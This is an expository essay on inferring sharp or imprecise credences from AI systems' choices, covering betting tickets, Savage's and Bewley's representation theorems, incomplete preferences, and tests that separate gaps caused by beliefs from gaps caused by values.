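# Imprecise credences from incomplete or sparse AI choice data

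## How beliefs are read off an AI's choices

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices relate to its beliefs and desires, and one of its oldest methods infers the beliefs from the choices. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). A credence is sharp when a single number expresses it. It is imprecise when the best description of the belief state is a set of probability functions that may assign the proposition different numbers.

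Researchers now apply the method to AI systems, chiefly large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Gaps in the resulting records of choices raise the possibility that an AI has imprecise credences.

### The betting ticket

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if some event E happens, say rain tomorrow, and nothing otherwise. What is it worth to an agent with credence p in E? Utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the agent's credence that it will come about. Assume for now that value is linear in money, so that each extra unit of money adds the same utility. Buying the ticket at price x then brings 1 − x if it rains and −x if it stays dry, and the expected utility of buying is

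p(1 − x) + (1 − p)(−x) = p − x.

An agent is offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. If its credence in rain is p, its expected gain from buying the bet is p minus the price, while keeping the money brings 0. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore buys at any price below p and passes at any price above it. If it would pay up to 0.7 and no more, its credence in rain is 0.7.

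The same test can take other forms. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) fixes a threshold probability and builds bets, insurance policies and contracts around it. With a threshold of 0.25, the model must decide whether to give up a certain 100 for 400 if the event happens. A model with a steady credence should switch from no to yes at the same threshold in every version. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) uses the ticket itself, a share that pays 1 if a proposition holds, and takes the model's probability of answering yes as the price. The price has to be the same for every paraphrase of the question, because otherwise a trader could buy at the low price, sell at the high one and profit whether or not the proposition is true.

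In *Truth and Probability*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey thought that betting was a fundamentally sound but inexact way to measure belief. An extra pound means less to someone who already has many. People may also enjoy or hate betting, and being offered a bet may change their opinion. So he looked for a way to measure belief and value together, from preferences alone.

### What the theorems deliver

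Ramsey's procedure begins with a proposition whose truth the agent does not care about in itself. If the agent is indifferent between getting the better of two prizes when the proposition is true and getting it when the proposition is false, its credence in that proposition is one half. Even-odds gambles on that proposition can then be used to compare differences in value and assign numbers to outcomes. Any other credence can be calculated from these numbers. If the agent is indifferent between a certain outcome worth a and a gamble worth b if E happens and c if it does not, its credence in E is (a − c)/(b − c). For a gamble worth 1 if E happens and 0 if it does not, this equals the ticket price.

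The standard modern way to read beliefs off choices rests on Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out in full. Savage starts with states of the world, outcomes, and acts, which assign an outcome to every state. An agent that would rather stake a prize on E than on F counts as holding E more likely than F. If the agent's preferences among acts satisfy six axioms, exactly one probability function, together with a utility function, represents those preferences as maximising expected utility. The utility scale is fixed except for its zero point and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a shorter route in 1963 by letting acts lead to lotteries with known chances. Roughly, we can then compare a ticket that pays if it rains with a ticket on a roulette wheel, and adjust the wheel's chance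 of winning until the agent is indifferent.

A precise representation theorem derives a single probability function from an agent's preferences. It does not follow that the agent actually has those credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* reports the objection that an agent's preferences could satisfy Savage's axioms and still be quite disconnected from its beliefs, and that some other formula might match its psychology better. The reply there is an inference to the best explanation. If an agent chooses exactly as an expected-utility maximiser with that probability function would, the simplest explanation is that the function describes its beliefs.

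The result also depends on its axioms, and the most important one here is completeness. It requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is a strong demand, because an agent might reasonably have no ranking of some options. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between making two more people literate and having two more people reach the age of sixty. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires a ranking in such cases. Most decision theorists ask only that an agent with gaps in its preferences be able to fill them in without breaking the other axioms.

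Having no ranking of two options is different from being indifferent between them. An agent that is indifferent between the rain ticket and 0.45 in cash will take the ticket as soon as someone adds a penny to it. An agent with no ranking of the two may still have none after the penny is added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses this insensitivity to small improvements against the behaviourist claim that the difference could never show up in choices. But a single forced choice, in which the agent must pick one of the listed options, does hide the difference. If preferring an option just means choosing it, then an agent that is forced to choose automatically has complete preferences.

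*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines a model offered A and B as perfectly complete if it puts no probability on any token except those for "A" and "B". This is a good measure of whether the model picks one of the options offered, but a model that has merely learned to answer in the requested format would also score perfectly, whether or not it ranks the options. Theorems that drop the completeness axiom in general yield a set of probability functions, whereas Savage's theorem yields only one.

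### Why an AI's choices bear on its beliefs

Nothing so far shows that a language model has beliefs to measure. Interpretationism, the view that gives choices the most weight, holds that a system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) traces it to the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), give it three working criteria. An explanation in terms of beliefs and desires should predict accurately, do so across a wide range of circumstances, and be easy to use. For example, the explanation that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy to use, but it has no predictive power because nobody can say independently when an apple will want to.

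Language models are better candidates for having beliefs than apples are. A model told that Lu is a professor of French history may go on to say that Lu teaches, does research and reads French. One could in principle derive those answers from the training data and the network's weights, but hardly anyone could in practice. Attributing to the model the belief that Lu is a French historian predicts most of them at once. Lederman and Mahowald add that some inconsistency is tolerable, as speech errors are in people, but that if a model gave radically inconsistent answers about everything, an interpretationist would conclude that it had no beliefs at all.

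Interpretationists hold that having a belief consists in a pattern of behaviour, so they treat choices as more than evidence of a hidden state. Choices also carry information about degree of belief that plain assertions lack. A system with credence 0.6 in rain and one with credence 0.9 may both say that it will probably rain, but only the second will pay 0.8 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains.

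Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who write that a model is "75% confident" generally mean it literally. The phrase cannot just be shorthand for the model's next-token probabilities, because researchers attribute confidence in claims about the world as well as claims about text. Researchers also want more than useful, well-calibrated numbers. Many of them want to train honest models, and they point out that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person.

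Keeling and Street call the evidence on whether the literal claim is true inconclusive, and they also doubt the methods for measuring credences. One way to measure a model's credence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* is to ask how confident it is, but its reply is a random draw from several it might have given. Another is to ask a hundred times and count the answers, but the spread depends on sampling settings that the user picks. Keeling and Street think standard settings would fix that distortion, but they see no positive reason to expect credences to show up in the spread at all. A third is to read off the probability of the token "Yes", but "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the proposition, and it is unclear how to combine 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably" into a single credence.

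None of these three techniques offers the model a choice between options with different payoffs. Keeling and Street say that if researchers meant credence in the economist's sense, as something derived from an agent's preferences, they would cite consistent choices as evidence.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think choices would not help much either. One can promise a model a dollar if it rains, but one cannot pay it, and it is unclear that it would care about the money. They propose to look inside the network for a representation of truth, and set four conditions for calling one belief-like:

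- accuracy: it is mostly right where the model ought to know the answer;
- coherence: it roughly obeys logic and probability, and survives rephrasing;
- uniformity: it works the same way across subjects;
- use: the model relies on it in producing its output.

All four come in degrees and are hard to meet. In earlier work, the pair tested a probe, a small separate model that uses a language model's internal activity to classify sentences as true or false. It was right more than 80% of the time on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

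In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) question whether a model that has learned only to continue text has beliefs. They argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas the internal states of such a model are defective only if they predict the text badly, so those states are not beliefs, however much they represent. They think later training that rewards truthful answers can change this, and most models that people talk to have had such training.

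Part of Herrmann and Levinstein's case against inferring beliefs from behaviour is now dated, because they described models that do little besides answer prompts. Language agents pursue goals over many steps, which gives an interpreter much more behaviour to work with. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) already found suggestive, though not decisive, evidence of real plans in how language models play games.

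The problem of payment also has a partial answer. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test a model's stated probabilities against its decisions without assuming anything about what the model wants. They give the model a patient's details and ask for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they ask it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, anyone who knows that probability should learn nothing more about the patient from the decision. The mix of decisions should also shift steadily as the stated probability rises.

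The first condition failed for all four models on all four medical tasks, because the decisions always carried some information that the stated probabilities left out. The strongest models left out little. Adding the decision improved predictions of the true diagnosis by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The second condition was clearly violated in only one of the sixteen combinations of model and task. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that passing both tests would show only that the model behaves like some near-rational agent with those beliefs. That is most of what an interpretationist could ask for, though someone who thinks of credences as inner states will want more.

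### Where the record falls short

The theorems assume a complete record of preferences, which no experiment comes close to supplying. Ten states and two outcomes already give 1,024 acts and more than half a million pairs to compare, and Savage's axioms require infinitely many states. A real record might show only that the AI bought the rain ticket at 0.25, declined it at 0.65, and was never offered a price in between. Any credence from 0.25 to 0.65 fits this record. The range reflects the questioner's ignorance of the AI's credence, and further questions would narrow it.

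Sometimes an AI declines to answer a question, for reasons that may have nothing to do with uncertainty. Even when it declines because it is uncertain, its credence may be sharp. For example, if a wrong diagnosis carries a loss of 1 and deferring a loss of 0.2, an agent with any credence between 0.2 and 0.8 does best to defer.

Keeling and Street note that rewording a question also changes the probabilities models give, as with "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?". The size of the effect varies with the model. When Yamin and colleagues told models that squared error would determine their score, the stated probabilities of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 moved about as much as they did when the original prompt was repeated, while Llama's moved substantially more.

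### A set in place of a number

Philosophers call the set of probability functions that represents an agent's belief state its representor. Machine learning researchers usually call it a credal set. The belief state is often compared to a committee, with each function giving one member's opinion. If a representor contains three functions that give rain probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the lower probability of rain is 0.3, the smallest value, and the upper probability is 0.6, the largest.

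At a price of 0.25, the ticket is worth more than it costs on all three functions, and at 0.65 it is worth less on all three. At 0.45, the expected gain from buying is −0.15 on the first function, 0.05 on the second and 0.15 on the third, so the set alone does not determine whether to buy at that price.

The lower and upper values leave out part of the belief state. Suppose the same three functions give a train delay the probabilities 0.4, 0.55 and 0.65. Every function in the set gives the delay a higher probability than the rain, but someone who saw only the two ranges could not tell which event the agent considers more likely, because the ranges overlap heavily.

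Suppose an AI buys the rain ticket at 0.25 and passes at 0.65. At 0.45 it declines to choose, but buys when the question is reworded. This record fits the three-member representor, but it also fits a sharp credence near 0.45 in a system that avoids close calls and is sensitive to phrasing. When does such a record justify attributing a set of probabilities to the AI rather than a single one?

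## How incomplete preferences yield a set of probabilities

Since the 1960s, economists and statisticians have worked out what follows from Savage's axioms if they drop completeness and keep most of the others. A set of functions then represents the preferences. Depending on the theorem, these functions are utilities, probabilities or probability-utility pairs.

### Lotteries with known chances

The earliest result, in Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), concerns utility. Aumann considered lotteries whose chances the agent knows, such as a 30% chance of a prize, and let the agent leave some pairs of lotteries unranked. An agent that satisfies his other axioms still has a utility function u for which u(x) exceeds u(y) whenever the agent prefers x to y. But u(x) can also exceed u(y) when the agent has not ranked x and y. Suppose an agent prefers both the sea and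 the mountains to staying at home, but has no ranking of the sea and the mountains. Utilities of 0 for home, 1 for the sea and 2 for the mountains agree with these preferences, and so do 0, 2 and 1. Someone who inferred the agent's preferences from the first function would wrongly conclude that it prefers the mountains to the sea.

Aumann's theorem takes the chances in the lotteries as given, so it does not by itself yield a set of probabilities representing the agent's beliefs. One of the paper's theorems was also false as stated. In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) showed that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

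In 2004 Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok got agreement in both directions by using a whole set of utility functions. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, gives their condition. Write p ≿ q when the agent finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q. Then there is a set U of utility functions such that

p ≿ q if and only if the expected utility of p is at least that of q for every u in U.

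For the holidays, U could contain both of the functions above. Both rank either trip above staying at home, but they rank the two trips in opposite orders, so the agent has no ranking between the trips. The theorem assumes that preferences are transitive and continuous and satisfy independence, the axiom that mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportions, never changes how they compare. Dubra and his co-authors left open whether the result also holds for lotteries with finitely many outcomes drawn from an arbitrary set of prizes. Leonetti proved that it holds exactly when the set of prizes is countable.

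### One utility and many probabilities

To get from here to beliefs, one swaps the roles of the two functions. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, points out that the same mathematics covers a fixed probability with many utilities and a fixed utility with many probabilities. The economist Truman Bewley had proved the second kind of result in 1986. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, state a version of it for acts f and g, whose outcomes depend on which state s of the world obtains. There is one utility function u and a set Π of probability functions such that

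f ≿ g if and only if Σ π(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ π(s)u(g(s)) for every π in Π.

Most discussions of representors rely on a theorem that represents incomplete preferences with a set of probability functions, Π. The agent prefers act f to act g when every function in Π gives f the higher expected utility, and has no ranking when some functions favor f and others favor g. If the preferences are complete, Π contains a single function, as in Savage's representation.

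Take the rain ticket again, with utility linear in money. Suppose an agent finds the ticket at least as good as 0.3 in cash, finds 0.6 in cash at least as good as the ticket, and has no ranking of the ticket against amounts in between. Write the difference between two acts as a pair of numbers, the gain if it rains and the gain if it stays dry. The ticket minus 0.3 in cash is (0.7, −0.3), and 0.6 in cash minus the ticket is (−0.4, 0.6). A probability p of rain respects both preferences if

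0.7p − 0.3(1 − p) ≥ 0 and −0.4p + 0.6(1 − p) ≥ 0,

which is to say if p is at least 0.3 and at most 0.6. The representor is everything in that range.

The two preferences also commit the agent to choices on some bets it has never seen. Twice the first difference plus half the second is (1.2, −0.3), so the agent must accept a bet that wins 1.2 in rain and loses 0.3 in dry weather. The preferences don't settle whether it should buy the ticket at 0.45, because the expected value of buying is positive at one end of the probability range and negative at the other.

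### Why the set appears

Geometry explains why gaps in a ranking produce probabilities. We can draw each difference as an arrow from the origin of a graph, with the gain if it rains on the horizontal axis and the gain if it stays dry on the vertical axis.

Nau proves that the agent's ranking of f and g depends only on the direction of f − g. Suppose f′ − g′ points the same way, so that α(f − g) = (1 − α)(f′ − g′) for some α between 0 and 1. Rearranging gives αf + (1 − α)g′ = αg + (1 − α)f′. If f ≿ g, independence allows mixing f′ into both sides, which gives αf + (1 − α)f′ ≿ αg + (1 − α)f′. The right-hand side equals αf + (1 − α)g′, so independence also allows removing the shared αf, which leaves f′ ≿ g′.

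So stretching a preferred arrow gives another preferred arrow. Transitivity and independence together imply that adding two preferred arrows does too. A collection of arrows with these properties is a convex cone. With two states, the cone is a wedge with its point at the origin, and continuity implies that the wedge includes its edges.

We can draw a line through the origin that leaves the whole wedge on one side. This is called a supporting line, or a supporting hyperplane when there are more than two states. The arrow at right angles to the line, pointing to the wedge's side, has no negative entries because the wedge contains every arrow that gains in both states. This follows from monotonicity, the axiom that if f is at least as good as g in every state, it is at least as good overall. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) calls this axiom a bridge between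 the two levels. When scaled to add up to 1, the arrow's entries form a probability function.

In the rain example, the edge along (0.7, −0.3) has the perpendicular (0.3, 0.7), which corresponds to a 30% probability of rain. The edge along (−0.4, 0.6) has the perpendicular (0.6, 0.4), which corresponds to 60%. Lines that touch the wedge only at its tip give the probabilities between 30% and 60%.

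The geometry also explains why the probability functions all give f a higher expected utility than g only when the agent prefers f to g. If f − g lies outside the wedge, some line separates it from the wedge, and the corresponding probability function gives g the higher expected utility. With complete preferences the wedge becomes a half-plane, so only one line fits and there is only one probability function.

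Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, think the cone should be the starting point. They show that if there is a worst act, the cone is the same as a set of desirable gambles, meaning the gambles a person would accept. The cone can also represent preferences that no set of probabilities can.

### When values vary too

Bewley's theorem assumes that the agent has a single utility function, which is a strong assumption about a system with incomplete preferences. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, assume neither a single utility function nor a single probability function, and ask how far the preferences determine each.

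The agent compares horse lotteries, which assign a lottery with known chances to each state of the world. For example, one might give an even chance of $10 or $20 if the Republicans win the next presidential election, and otherwise a 25% chance of $5 and a 75% chance of $10. The agent must supply its own probability for the election, but the chances inside each lottery are the same for everyone. The theorem has five axioms.

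1. Strict preference is transitive, and no act is better than itself. This takes the place of the usual demand for a full ranking.
2. Preferences satisfy independence, as above, with the mixing done state by state. This makes the value of a mixture the weighted average of the values of its parts.
3. Preferences are continuous. Take two sequences of acts that converge to f and g, where each act in the first sequence is worse than its partner in the second. Then whatever is better than g is better than f, and whatever is worse than f is worse than g. This rules out infinitely small degrees of preference.
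4. Prizes keep their ranking from state to state. If the agent prefers one lottery to another outright, it also prefers to have that lottery in a given state when the two acts are alike in all other states, and the reverse holds too. The axiom skips states that are "potentially null", where the agent has no preference between any two acts that differ only there.
5. A similar condition covers the states that axiom 4 skips. Give the agent a lottery in one state and, in every other state, the worst prize with a tiny chance of the same lottery. However tiny that chance, the agent must rank two such acts as it ranks the two lotteries. This stops the values of prizes from running wild in states that the agent may consider impossible.

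Axiom 3 replaces a more familiar continuity axiom, under which, if g lies between f and h, some mixture of f and h is worse than g and another is better. That condition is too strong when preferences are incomplete. An agent might be sure that a prize is better than the worst prize and worse than the best, but have no idea where it falls between them. The agent would then leave the prize unranked against every mixture of best and worst, which violates the familiar axiom. Zaffalon and Miranda find that the familiar axiom also rules out an agent with no information at all, and they restrict the axiom to non-trivial preferences.

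The first three axioms give a convex set of functions that assign values to acts, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. These axioms do not fix any probabilities, because each value function can be split into a probability and a utility in infinitely many ways. For example, one can lower the probability of a state and raise the utility of everything that happens in it by the same factor. Axioms 4 and 5 are meant to limit the possible splits.

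### Why the set need not be convex

The set of probability/utility pairs, however, need not be convex. Suppose one agent gives rain a probability of 0.2 and a middling prize a utility of 0.2, on a scale from 0 for the worst prize to 1 for the best. A second agent has 0.8 for both. Averaging their values gives a compromise of 0.5 for both.

All three agents now choose between two acts whose payoffs depend on a fair coin and on whether it rains. If the coin lands heads and it rains, the first act pays the middling prize and the second pays the best prize. If the coin lands tails, the first act gives a 20% chance of the best prize, whether or not it rains. Otherwise, each act pays the worst prize. The first agent values the acts at 0.12 and 0.10, and the second agent values them at 0.42 and 0.40, so both prefer the first act. The compromise agent values them at 0.225 and 0.25, so it prefers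 the second.

Seidenfeld and colleagues cite their earlier theorem that if two agents differ in both beliefs and values, but agree on how to rank at least two prizes, the only probability-utility pairs that respect all their shared strict preferences are the agents' own two. They also describe a single agent that reports a short chain of strict preferences over acts with three states and three prizes. Once the agent learns that one of the states did not occur, the set of pairs that fit its preferences includes two pairs but not the one halfway between them.

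The problem arises because expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities. Averaging the two agents' values for each act preserves the preferences they share, but the result no longer comes from a single utility function. In the average of the two agents above, the middling prize is worth 0.68 if it rains and 0.32 if it stays dry. The problem disappears when either the probability or the utility is fully determinate, and Seidenfeld and colleagues accept convexity in that case. This is why the representor in Bewley's theorem can be an interval.

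The same two agents show why the 1995 theorem guarantees only "almost state-independent" utilities. We can add two strict preferences to the ones they share, so that the middling prize is better than a 20% chance of the best prize and worse than an 80% chance. The first agent is indifferent in the first comparison and the second agent is indifferent in the second, so neither fits the enlarged preferences. No other state-independent pair fit even the original ones. The enlarged preferences still satisfy all five axioms, and mixtures of the two agents fit them. A mixture of 99% of the first agent and 1% of the second values the middling prize at about 0.22 in rain and 0.20 in dry weather, and a more lopsided mixture brings these two values closer together.

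Utilities are almost state-independent if, for any finite list of prizes and any ε above zero, there is an agreeing pair under which each prize's utility stays within ε of a constant across a set of states with total probability of at least 1 − ε.

### Nau's stronger axiom

Nau's version is easier to work with because it takes "at least as good as" as the basic relation, uses finitely many states and prizes, and assumes a best and a worst prize. Without a state-independence axiom, preferences give a closed convex set of value functions. Nau shows that adding the usual axiom guarantees only that at least one of these functions is a probability/utility pair. The axiom extends preferences between constant lotteries from one event to another, and an agent whose preferences have many gaps may have few preferences of this kind.

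This can leave the bounds too loose. In one of Nau's examples, with three states and three prizes, the agent's stated preferences and the usual axioms imply that the expected utility of one lottery is at least 0.5, but it is above 0.564 under every genuine pair that fits those preferences. Nau proposes a stronger axiom that also covers preferences between mixtures. If a preference still holds after mixing in a pair of lotteries that pay only in one event, it must also hold when they pay only in another event, with the proportions adjusted for how probable the two events could be. Applying the axiom once raises the lower bound to 0.54, and applying it repeatedly brings the bound towards 0.564. Under this axiom, the set of value functions is the convex hull of genuine pairs, meaning the pairs and all their weighted averages.

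Seidenfeld suggested that Nau could take a shorter route by inferring that an agent prefers A to B whenever preferring B to A would break the axioms. Nau replies that dropping completeness is meant to let an agent find two options non-comparable. An agent should choose the option it prefers if there is one, but it may also choose an option without preferring it. If someone interpreting an AI's choices fills every gap by elimination, they will report a narrower set of credences than the AI's preferences support.

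### How unique the set is

Given the utility function, the preferences in Bewley's theorem fix exactly one closed convex set of probabilities, but many smaller, non-convex sets produce the same preferences. For example, a committee whose members give rain probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 ranks every pair of bets on rain the same way as the full interval from 0.3 to 0.6, because an expected gain that is positive at both ends is positive throughout. Choices between pairs of bets therefore cannot show whether the committee includes the member who gives 0.5, though choices from larger menus sometimes can.

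Strict preferences reveal slightly more than weak ones. If an agent strictly prefers a bet on E to any known chance of the same prize up to and including 0.6, then every probability in its set must give E more than 0.6. If its strict preference holds only for chances below 0.6, the set also includes a probability that gives E exactly 0.6. Seidenfeld and colleagues distinguish these two cases, but theories that start from weak preference do not. Testing an AI's choices against a finite number of known chances could not reveal the difference.

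State-independence leaves a much larger ambiguity. Suppose an agent's credences in rain run from 0.3 to 0.6, and a unit of money is worth twice as much to it in wet weather. It will choose the same bets as an agent whose credences run from about 0.46 to 0.75 and who values money equally in all weather. The theorems use the second description by convention. Nau calls the assumption behind this convention ultimately arbitrary and untestable, and Seidenfeld and colleagues decline to say that their probability-utility pairs identify the agent's actual beliefs and values. Savage's theorem has the same weakness, so the problem is not specific to sets of probabilities.

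### Axioms an AI could fail

Without the completeness axiom, the theorems can apply to an AI that leaves some options unranked, but they still require the other axioms, which an AI can break in ordinary ways.

A trained refusal can break continuity. Suppose a model prefers a good outcome G to a modest outcome B, but prefers B to any gamble with a chance of a forbidden outcome F, however small. If a gamble yields G whenever it doesn't yield F, it converges to G as the chance of F shrinks to zero. Each such gamble is worse than B, so axiom 3 implies that anything better than B is also better than G. But G is better than B, so G would have to be better than itself, which is impossible. Therefore no set of ordinary expected utilities, however wide, can represent the model's preferences.

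State-independence can fail when bets concern the AI itself. For example, an AI agent might be offered a ticket that awards it computing time if its operators permanently shut it down tomorrow. The prize would be useless to the agent if it won, so it may be willing to give up nothing for the ticket even if it is nearly certain of the shutdown. An interpreter who applied the theorem mechanically would report that the agent's credence in the shutdown is zero.

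An AI violates independence if it strictly prefers a ticket on a fair coin both to a ticket on rain and to a ticket on no rain, although this pattern looks like a textbook sign of imprecise credences. People often choose this way in Daniel Ellsberg's urn experiments, which *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) cites as evidence against Savage's axioms. If the AI prefers the coin ticket to the no-rain ticket, independence requires it to prefer the coin ticket to an even mixture of the coin and no-rain tickets. If it also prefers the coin ticket to the rain ticket, it must prefer that mixture to an even mixture of the rain and no-rain tickets. But this last mixture pays with a chance of one half in any weather, so it is equivalent to the coin ticket, and the AI would have to strictly prefer the coin ticket to itself. In Bewley's model, an agent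 whose credences in rain range from 0.3 to 0.6 doesn't rank the coin ticket against either weather ticket, so a steady preference for the coin requires a different decision rule.

Failures of transitivity do less damage, because the preferences can still be represented, though by a collection of sets, which is more complicated to attribute to an AI than a representor. Leonetti shows that independence and reflexivity (every lottery is at least as good as itself) are enough for a representation by a family of sets of utility functions, where p ≿ q when each set contains at least one function that ranks p at least as high as q. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) gives a similar result for beliefs. If an agent of the kind it studies ranks every pair but not transitively, it can be represented by a collection of sets of probabilities, and f is at least as good as g when all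 the probabilities in at least one set agree that it is.

All of these theorems also assume there is a stable preference to represent. Cailloux and Destercke count someone as preferring a to b only if the attraction to a lasts a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes in how the options appear. People often fail this test. In one experiment they report, 48% of 104 subjects chose a full clean-up of a polluted beach at $750,000 a year over a partial one at $250,000. When the experimenters asked another 170 people for the figure that would make two programmes equally good, and inferred preferences from their answers, only 12% favoured the full clean-up.

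Rewording causes a similar problem for language models. The theorems define an act as a function from states to outcomes, so two descriptions of the same bet describe the same act. If a model buys the rain ticket under one wording and refuses it under another, it has not yet shown a preference that Bewley's theorem could represent with a set of probabilities.

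## Whether a gap in preference comes from beliefs or from values

Someone who cannot choose between two insurance policies may be unsure how likely they are to fall ill, or unsure how much risk they can tolerate. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, give this example and note that the two problems call for different help. Better information about the illness would not help someone who is unsure about their attitude to risk.

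Whether we attribute a gap in an AI's preferences to its beliefs or its values depends on what we assume. In Bewley's theorem, every gap comes from the agent's beliefs, but only because the theorem assumes a single utility function. If we assume a single probability function instead, the same gaps count as unsettled values.

### Two explanations of one gap

Suppose Ana and Ben each compare the rain ticket with various amounts of cash. Both prefer the ticket to any amount below 0.36, prefer any amount above 0.6 to the ticket, and decline to choose in between.

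Bewley's theorem describes gaps in preference like Ana's, because her utility is linear in money and her credences in rain range from 0.36 to 0.6.

Ben's credence in rain is exactly 0.6, but he has not settled how much he dislikes risk. He has two utility functions, one that values an amount c at c and one that values it at √c. Both give the ticket an expected utility of 0.6. The linear function ranks the cash above the ticket if c is above 0.6, and the square-root function does so if c is above 0.36, so the two functions rank the options differently for every amount in between.

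More bets on the weather may not show whether a gap comes from beliefs or from values. If the ticket pays in dry weather instead, Ana declines to choose when the amount offered is between 0.4 and 0.64, and Ben when it is between 0.16 and 0.4. But this difference helps us tell the two sources apart only if we already know that Ana's utility is linear. A third person could have credences in rain from 0.49 to 0.6 and a single utility function that gives the amounts 0.16, 0.36, 0.4 and 0.6 the values 0.4, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.6. This person would decline exactly the same choices as Ben on both tickets, purely because of imprecise credences.

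### Stating the chances

Bets with known chances are better for telling whether a gap comes from beliefs or from values. Suppose the ticket pays if a roulette wheel lands on a winning number, and we tell Ana and Ben that this happens 60% of the time. Ana now has a single probability, so she can rank the ticket against every amount of cash. Ben still declines to rank it against amounts between 0.36 and 0.6, because his gap comes from his values rather than his beliefs about the weather.

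A second comparison removes the effect of values. We can offer the rain ticket against a wheel ticket with the same prize, and vary the wheel's chance of winning. Under any utility function that ranks the prize above nothing, the ticket with the better chance of winning is better, so Ben switches at 60%. Ana declines whenever the wheel's chance is between 36% and 60%.

A third person, Cleo, has both problems. Her credences in rain run from 0.5 to 0.6, and she has two utility functions, one linear and one that values an amount c at c^0.68. She declines the same choices between the rain ticket and cash as the other two. The table shows the range in which each person declines.

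| | Rain ticket against cash | Rain ticket against a wheel ticket with the same prize | 60% wheel ticket against cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (many probabilities) | 0.36 to 0.6 | 36% to 60% | none |
| Ben (many utilities) | 0.36 to 0.6 | none | 0.36 to 0.6 |
| Cleo (both) | 0.36 to 0.6 | 50% to 60% | 0.47 to 0.6 |

If an agent ranks the prizes when we state the probabilities, but not when it has to judge the probabilities itself, this suggests the gap comes from its beliefs. If it still declines to rank the prizes when we state the probabilities, its values are at least part of the reason, and the comparison with equal prizes shows whether its beliefs also contribute.

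*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) distinguishes indecisiveness in beliefs, where an agent has many probabilities and one utility, from indecisiveness in tastes, where it has one probability and many utilities. The paper proves that, given independence and continuity, a single further condition covers both kinds of agent. It describes this condition as a partial completeness property because the condition restores some of what the completeness axiom required. Ana and Ben both satisfy it, and Cleo does not. An observer who knew that an AI satisfied it could therefore rule out a mixture, but would still have to find out which of the two kinds of agent the AI was.

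Galaabaatar and Karni (2013), in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, allow for both at once. In the form that Nielsen and Rigotti give, there is a set Π of probability functions and a set U of utility functions such that

f ≿ g if and only if Σ π(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ π(s)u(g(s)) for every π in Π and every u in U.

Ana is the special case where U has one member, and Ben is the case where Π has one. In 2006 Nau thought that pairing every probability in Π with every utility in U lacked a compelling basis in axioms, although an analyst who assesses the two separately ends up with this pairing. Galaabaatar and Karni later supplied axioms for representations with many probabilities and many utilities.

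### The test on people

Nielsen and Rigotti ran the stated-chances test on more than 1,300 human subjects across their treatments. In the main version, the lotteries depended on whether the Merriam-Webster dictionary's word of the day would be a verb on some future date. One lottery paid $2 if the word was a verb and $14 if it was not. Subjects could say they did not know which of two lotteries they preferred. The experimenters estimated each subject's preferences from the other answers, used the estimate to predict the subject's choice in a question the subject never saw, and paid out the predicted choice. Subjects therefore had little reason to answer when they did not know.

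In the main sample, 39% of subjects said at least once that they did not know, though this happened in only about 3% of comparisons. Imprecise beliefs explained little of this, which suggests that most of these subjects' gaps came from their values, like Ben's, rather than from their beliefs, like Ana's. Among subjects who said they were uncertain of their probability for a verb, 43% left some pair unranked, compared with 36% of those who said they were certain. Subjects who gave wider ranges of probability were no more likely to leave gaps. When the experimenters replaced the word of the day with an event that had a stated probability of one third or one half, the same share of subjects left gaps, and the number of gaps fell only slightly.

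Other evidence favours Ana. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl designed choices in which some patterns fit Bewley's model but not models that assume completeness. They report evidence of gaps that come from having many probabilities for an ambiguous event. Because people are divided in this way, there is no sensible default for language models, and an interpreter has to run the test on each one.

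### When the value of a prize depends on the event

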